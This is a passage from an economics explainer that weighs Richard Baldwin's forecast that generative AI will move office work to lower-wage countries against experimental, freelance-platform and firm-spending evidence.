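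In *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026), easier entry also narrows wage gaps, with nurse practitioners and paralegals among the examples. But AI saves the most time in occupations that require the most expertise, which widens the gaps again, and inequality rises overall. Workers at the very top gain most, because few others are close enough to qualifying for their jobs, even with AI's help. Lower-paid workers get little direct benefit, though their wages rise somewhat as others move up and leave fewer people competing for their jobs. Althoff and Reichardt instead find that productivity gains are spread fairly evenly across occupations. Both studies rely on language models' ratings of what AI can do, so neither is conclusive.

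Payroll records offer a more direct check on one part of the theory. If AI makes experience less valuable, employers should be more willing to hire people with little of it. But in the American data that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen studied, young workers have lost ground in exposed occupations. If AI is the cause, so far it seems to substitute better for what new graduates know than for what their older colleagues have learned on the job.

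## Why did he expect generative AI to move office work abroad?

Baldwin also applied his levelling argument across borders, expecting generative AI to narrow the gap in quality between office workers in poor and rich countries. Their pay will take longer to converge, so in the meantime firms in rich countries get better value by hiring abroad. In his Tokyo slides, he concluded that generative AI makes domestic and foreign online workers better substitutes for each other.

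He expected this to matter most for intermediate services such as accounting, IT support and marketing, which firms buy from other firms. In *Globalization isn't dead, it's transforming* (Baldwin, 2023), he put them at 30% of all gross spending in wealthy nations and argued that governments do little to restrict trade in them. For example, a foreigner needs a degree and a registration to sell architectural services in Switzerland, but a Swiss architect can have somebody in India design the stairwells, and only the architect checks the work. The main obstacle is the difficulty of working with somebody far away, which technology can reduce. Emerging economies also have plenty of workers who already do this kind of work for local firms.

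In that column Baldwin still expected telemigrants to provoke a backlash in rich countries. Eighteen months later, according to RIETI, he told his Tokyo audience that moving back-office jobs abroad had provoked no backlash. That may only mean that few voters have lost a job this way.

Baldwin's language had become bolder by May 2026. In his Bangkok slides, he compared language models to the film *The Matrix*, whose characters load skills straight into their brains, and predicted "Bangalores galore", meaning many more cities that live by exporting services. IMA India reports that he had in mind places such as Nairobi, Bogotá, Quito and Cape Town, and that he expected the boom to narrow income gaps between countries. In November he published *The Global Office: How Globalisation's Frontier is Shifting from Factories to Offices* (Baldwin, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working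 paper.

In a short quiz for IMD, Baldwin (2024) noted that emerging economies' exports of modern services had grown by 59% since 2016, compared with 41% for developed countries. Most of that growth came before ChatGPT, so it supports his general view of services trade more than his claim about generative AI.

### Quality per dollar

In an invented example, an American charges $40 an hour. A foreign worker charges $20, and the employer spends another $12 an hour on supervising someone in a distant time zone. AI raises the quality of the American's work by 10% and the foreigner's by 30%, the same percentages Baldwin used for high and low earners within a country.

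| | Cost per hour | Quality without AI | Quality per dollar | Quality with AI | Quality per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American worker | $40 | 80 | 2.00 | 88 | 2.20 |
| Foreign worker | $32 | 60 | 1.88 | 78 | 2.44 |

The American is slightly better value without AI, but with AI the foreign worker is better value by about 11%, even though the American still does better work. The foreign worker loses that advantage if their wage rises by more than 17%, to above about $23.45. Baldwin's argument therefore depends on wages rising more slowly than productivity, which he expected them to do.

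How much work would move depends on how readily employers switch. In the kind of trade model that Baldwin and Dingel used for their 2021 estimate, the ratio of spending on foreign workers to spending on domestic ones changes by a factor of

(g_F ÷ g_D)^(σ−1)

Here g_F and g_D are the factors by which quality per dollar rises for foreign and domestic workers (1.3 and 1.1 in the example), and σ again measures how readily buyers switch. If σ is 5, the ratio almost doubles. An employer that spent 2% of its budget for office work abroad would now spend just under 4%. The foreign workers would benefit greatly, but most of the domestic ones would hardly notice. If AI also makes employers switch more readily, σ rises and more of the spending moves abroad.

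Baldwin told both audiences to expect a "global tidal wave of talent". This model is too weak to support that forecast, but the hockey-stick model from the 2021 paper, in which many tasks move abroad at nearly the same time, would support it. Generative AI might set off such a shift because it improves work on many tasks at once, but the paper lacked evidence for one, and Baldwin gave none in either talk.

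Quality per dollar can also be a misleading measure, because a client who needs one good legal opinion gains nothing from two mediocre ones. Baldwin said in Tokyo that the best service often wins over the cheapest, which is why Switzerland exports so many services despite its high wages. For work like that, AI helps the foreign worker only if it lifts her work above the client's minimum standard.

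### Simultaneous speech translation

Baldwin's argument had relied on machine translation since 2019, but mostly for text. Simultaneous speech translation, which translates speech almost as it is spoken, would let people who share no language converse fairly naturally through earphones. With older tools, speakers have to pause for each translation. In December 2024 he thought one earpiece on sale was already close to simultaneous, and he expected the technology to be widespread soon.

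Baldwin expected generative AI to enlarge the pool of people a firm could hire. An invited contributor to *The Future of Trade*, published by the Geneva science and diplomacy foundation GESDA, makes much the same case and expects most workers in emerging economies to speak "good enough English" through an app. In his IMD quiz, Baldwin warned English speakers to prepare for "much tougher competition".

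Outsourcing workers in India and the Philippines also have reason to worry, since their industries grew partly because they speak good English. IMA India reports that this advantage is becoming harder to maintain, and that skilled workers in Latin America, Southeast Asia, Africa and China could become rivals. Baldwin thought Japan could gain as well, because its service workers are highly regarded but many foreign clients cannot talk to them.

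He also expected generative AI to help with cultural differences. During a lecture at IMD, he asked ChatGPT for a speech welcoming new employees, and a participant said it sounded American. Baldwin then asked for South African and British versions, and ChatGPT tailored them "somewhat successfully", according to RIETI. He suggested that call-centre employees in India could adapt to foreign customers in the same way.

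There is some evidence that translation increases trade. Rogelberg (2026), in *The AI boom hasn’t stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, cites research by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who found that machine translation of eBay listings raised international exports by 17.5%. But a listing is a short product description, while a client discussing her tax return has to explain what she wants and notice when the accountant has misunderstood. Translation errors could also cost her much more.

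### The experiment with American and South African workers

Baldwin tested the main part of his argument with Michael Wade and Benjamin Bjerkan-Wade. They hired 200 online professionals with at least a university education: 50 Americans and 50 South Africans who used generative AI, and 50 of each who did not. The Americans cost twice as much. Everyone did the same three tasks:

- draft an email explaining a product to a new client in a culturally sensitive way
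- come up with an idea for a 90-second advertisement that would work in different settings
- analyse a table of sales figures for growth trends

The researchers used a rubric and language-processing software to score the 600 answers automatically on qualities such as professionalism, cultural sensitivity and technical accuracy. They also recorded how quickly people worked. The Americans scored higher on every task, with and without AI. AI raised average scores in both countries but raised the South Africans' more, so the gap narrowed on all three tasks.

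The researchers then paid American online professionals to guess whether each answer came from an American or a foreigner. The evaluators guessed correctly 60% of the time when the workers had not used AI, but Baldwin's slides describe the guesses as "basically random" when the workers had used it. Wade, Baldwin and Bjerkan-Wade (2025) published the experiment in *Harvard Business Review* as *Research: Gen AI Changes the Value Proposition of Foreign Remote Workers*. They concluded that AI makes foreign remote workers more interchangeable with domestic ones, and advised firms to look for talent more widely and give remote workers AI tools.

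The guessing result is less impressive than it sounds, because the evaluators were not much good at spotting foreigners to begin with. Tossing a coin would have given them 50%, and recognising one answer in five and guessing the rest would have given them 60%. AI therefore removed a fairly faint trace of foreignness. The Americans still scored higher, so failing to identify a foreigner's work does not mean it is equally good.

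The scores are better evidence for Baldwin, but each task comparison involves only 50 people per group, and the tasks were short. A telemigrant who joins a team for a year also has to learn how the firm works, attend meetings at awkward hours and handle requests that nobody has written down properly. South Africa is also an easy case because its professionals generally work in English, so the result is weak evidence of how a Colombian accountant relying on translation would do.

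Baldwin inferred from the difference in pay that employers would hire more South Africans next time. That is plausible, but the experiment did not let employers choose whom to hire. It also had no group in which ChatGPT did the tasks alone. If ChatGPT's unedited answers would have scored as well as the South Africans', employers might not need to pay either the South Africans or the Americans.

### Evidence from freelance platforms

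Freelance platforms are a good place to look for such a change because clients there can switch suppliers within days. So far, clients seem to be buying less of the work that AI can do. Betai and Chen (2026), in *Automation without Borders*, studied a large platform on which 91% of transactions cross a border. For each of more than 2,700 skills, they asked a GPT model 100 times how well generative AI could do the work with minimal human input. They then compared skills more exposed to AI with less exposed ones from January 2022 to December 2024.

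They estimate that, at the average level of exposure, ChatGPT's arrival reduced the number of contracts going to developing countries by 34% and the number of active workers there by 35%. In their slides, the value of the work falls by 43% in one place and 53% in another, and the lower figure fits their regression better. They found no effect on freelancers in developed countries. These results are a serious problem for Baldwin's argument, which implies that freelancers in poor countries should have gained at the expense of those in rich ones.

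Betai and Chen did find some of the levelling he expected, as quality improved among workers who had received lower ratings before ChatGPT. But the top 1% of workers increased their share of jobs and earnings by 17 to 20 percentage points. Workers who kept working had 37% fewer jobs, but each job paid 41% more on average, so their earnings did not clearly change. Clients seem to have stopped outsourcing simple tasks while still paying people for complicated ones.

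More recent data from Upwork fit Baldwin's view better. In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, Siddiq and Zhang (2026) followed 49,610 freelancers and 2.26 million contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. They rated each type of work's exposure by the share of its tasks that a language model could help someone finish in half the time. After ChatGPT's release, the number of contracts for translation, the most exposed type of work, fell by about 7% relative to work with no exposure. In the last four quarters, the fall was 9.6%.

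Siddiq and Zhang also studied what clients were looking for, using a statistical model that predicted how many contracts each freelancer would win based on her profile. They measured how much each part of the profile contributed to the prediction. In the most exposed work, the contribution of skills, credentials and reputation fell by 7.8% relative to unexposed work, while that of price rose by 1.1%. Demand also shifted towards cheaper freelancers. The shift was not statistically significant over the whole period, but by the last four quarters the gap in demand between more expensive and cheaper freelancers had narrowed by 7.9%.

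This is close to what Baldwin means by better substitutes, because clients who think AI will make everyone's work similar have less reason to pay for an impressive CV. But Siddiq and Zhang did not separate American freelancers from foreign ones, and a cheap freelancer may be American. Their sample also includes only people who had already won a contract in 2022. If AI has since allowed many newcomers in poor countries to start selling services, as Baldwin predicted, the data would not include them.

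Firms' spending records show money moving from freelancers to AI companies. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) used records from thousands of firms that are customers of his employer, the expense-management company Ramp. Between late 2021 and the third quarter of 2025, freelance marketplaces' share of the firms' total spending fell from 0.66% to 0.14%, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in the second quarter of 2022 spent nothing on them three years later.

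To test whether one change caused the other, Stevens compared firms by how much they had relied on freelancers before ChatGPT. Among the firms that had relied on them most, each dollar cut from freelance spending went with an extra three cents spent on AI, compared with 30 cents in the next group. He interprets this as firms replacing labour with much cheaper software.

The three cents spent on AI did not necessarily replace a dollar of freelance work, though. A firm that relied heavily on freelancers in early 2022 may have been in the middle of an unusual project, in which case its spending would have fallen anyway. Stevens acknowledges that the heaviest users' spending was already unusually high in late 2021. Other firms may have given the work to their own staff or hired directly abroad. He does not distinguish foreign freelancers from domestic ones, so his figures show a threat to freelancing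 in general.

Freelance platforms are also only a small part of offshoring. In *Services Across Borders*, Patnaik describes how multinational firms have increasingly set up their own large service centres abroad. A bank that moves work from London to its own office in Bangalore would not appear in any of these studies.

Outsourcing firms in the Philippines were still growing in 2025. Rogelberg reports industry figures showing that call-centre employment there rose every year from 2016 and nearly doubled to 2 million. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argues that AI has made customer service cheaper, so companies are buying more of it. He may be right, but most of that decade passed before ChatGPT existed, so the figures don't show that AI helped the industry grow. They do count against the idea that AI has already destroyed it.

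### The person who checks the AI

According to IMA India's summary, Baldwin responds to the claim that AI will replace offshore workers by arguing that if a person must remain involved, it may make sense to employ someone in a country with lower wages, provided that quality and governance standards are met. These workers would be valuable for using AI well and exercising judgement, and AI would increase the range of tasks that firms could send them.

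This is a reasonable answer, but the same change also weakens the incentive to offshore. In the example above, hiring abroad saves $8 an hour, or $80 on a report that takes ten hours. If AI reduces the human work to one hour of checking, the firm saves only $8, which may not justify finding a foreign supplier and sharing confidential data. Even if the firm does send the checking abroad, it would have to send ten times as many reports to give foreign workers the same number of hours. Baldwin's argument requires the range of offshored work to grow faster than the human time in each task shrinks, which didn't happen on the platform that Betai and Chen studied.

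Checking may also be the part of the job where AI does least to narrow the skill gap between workers. A reviewer has to know when a plausible answer is wrong, and the BCG consultants in the experiment that Baldwin cited often missed such errors. Firms may prefer to leave checking to an experienced employee who knows the client, at least where mistakes are expensive.

Whether AI moves office work abroad could depend on how advanced the technology becomes. The business school IESE describes a model of trade between an advanced and an emerging economy, with all the computing power in the advanced one. In this model, basic AI reduces the advanced economy's net exports of complex problem-solving, and may even reverse the old pattern in which rich countries do the difficult work and poor countries do the routine work. This is fairly close to Baldwin's forecast. Sophisticated AI strengthens the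 old pattern, so some of the skilled work that Baldwin expects to move abroad could later move back.
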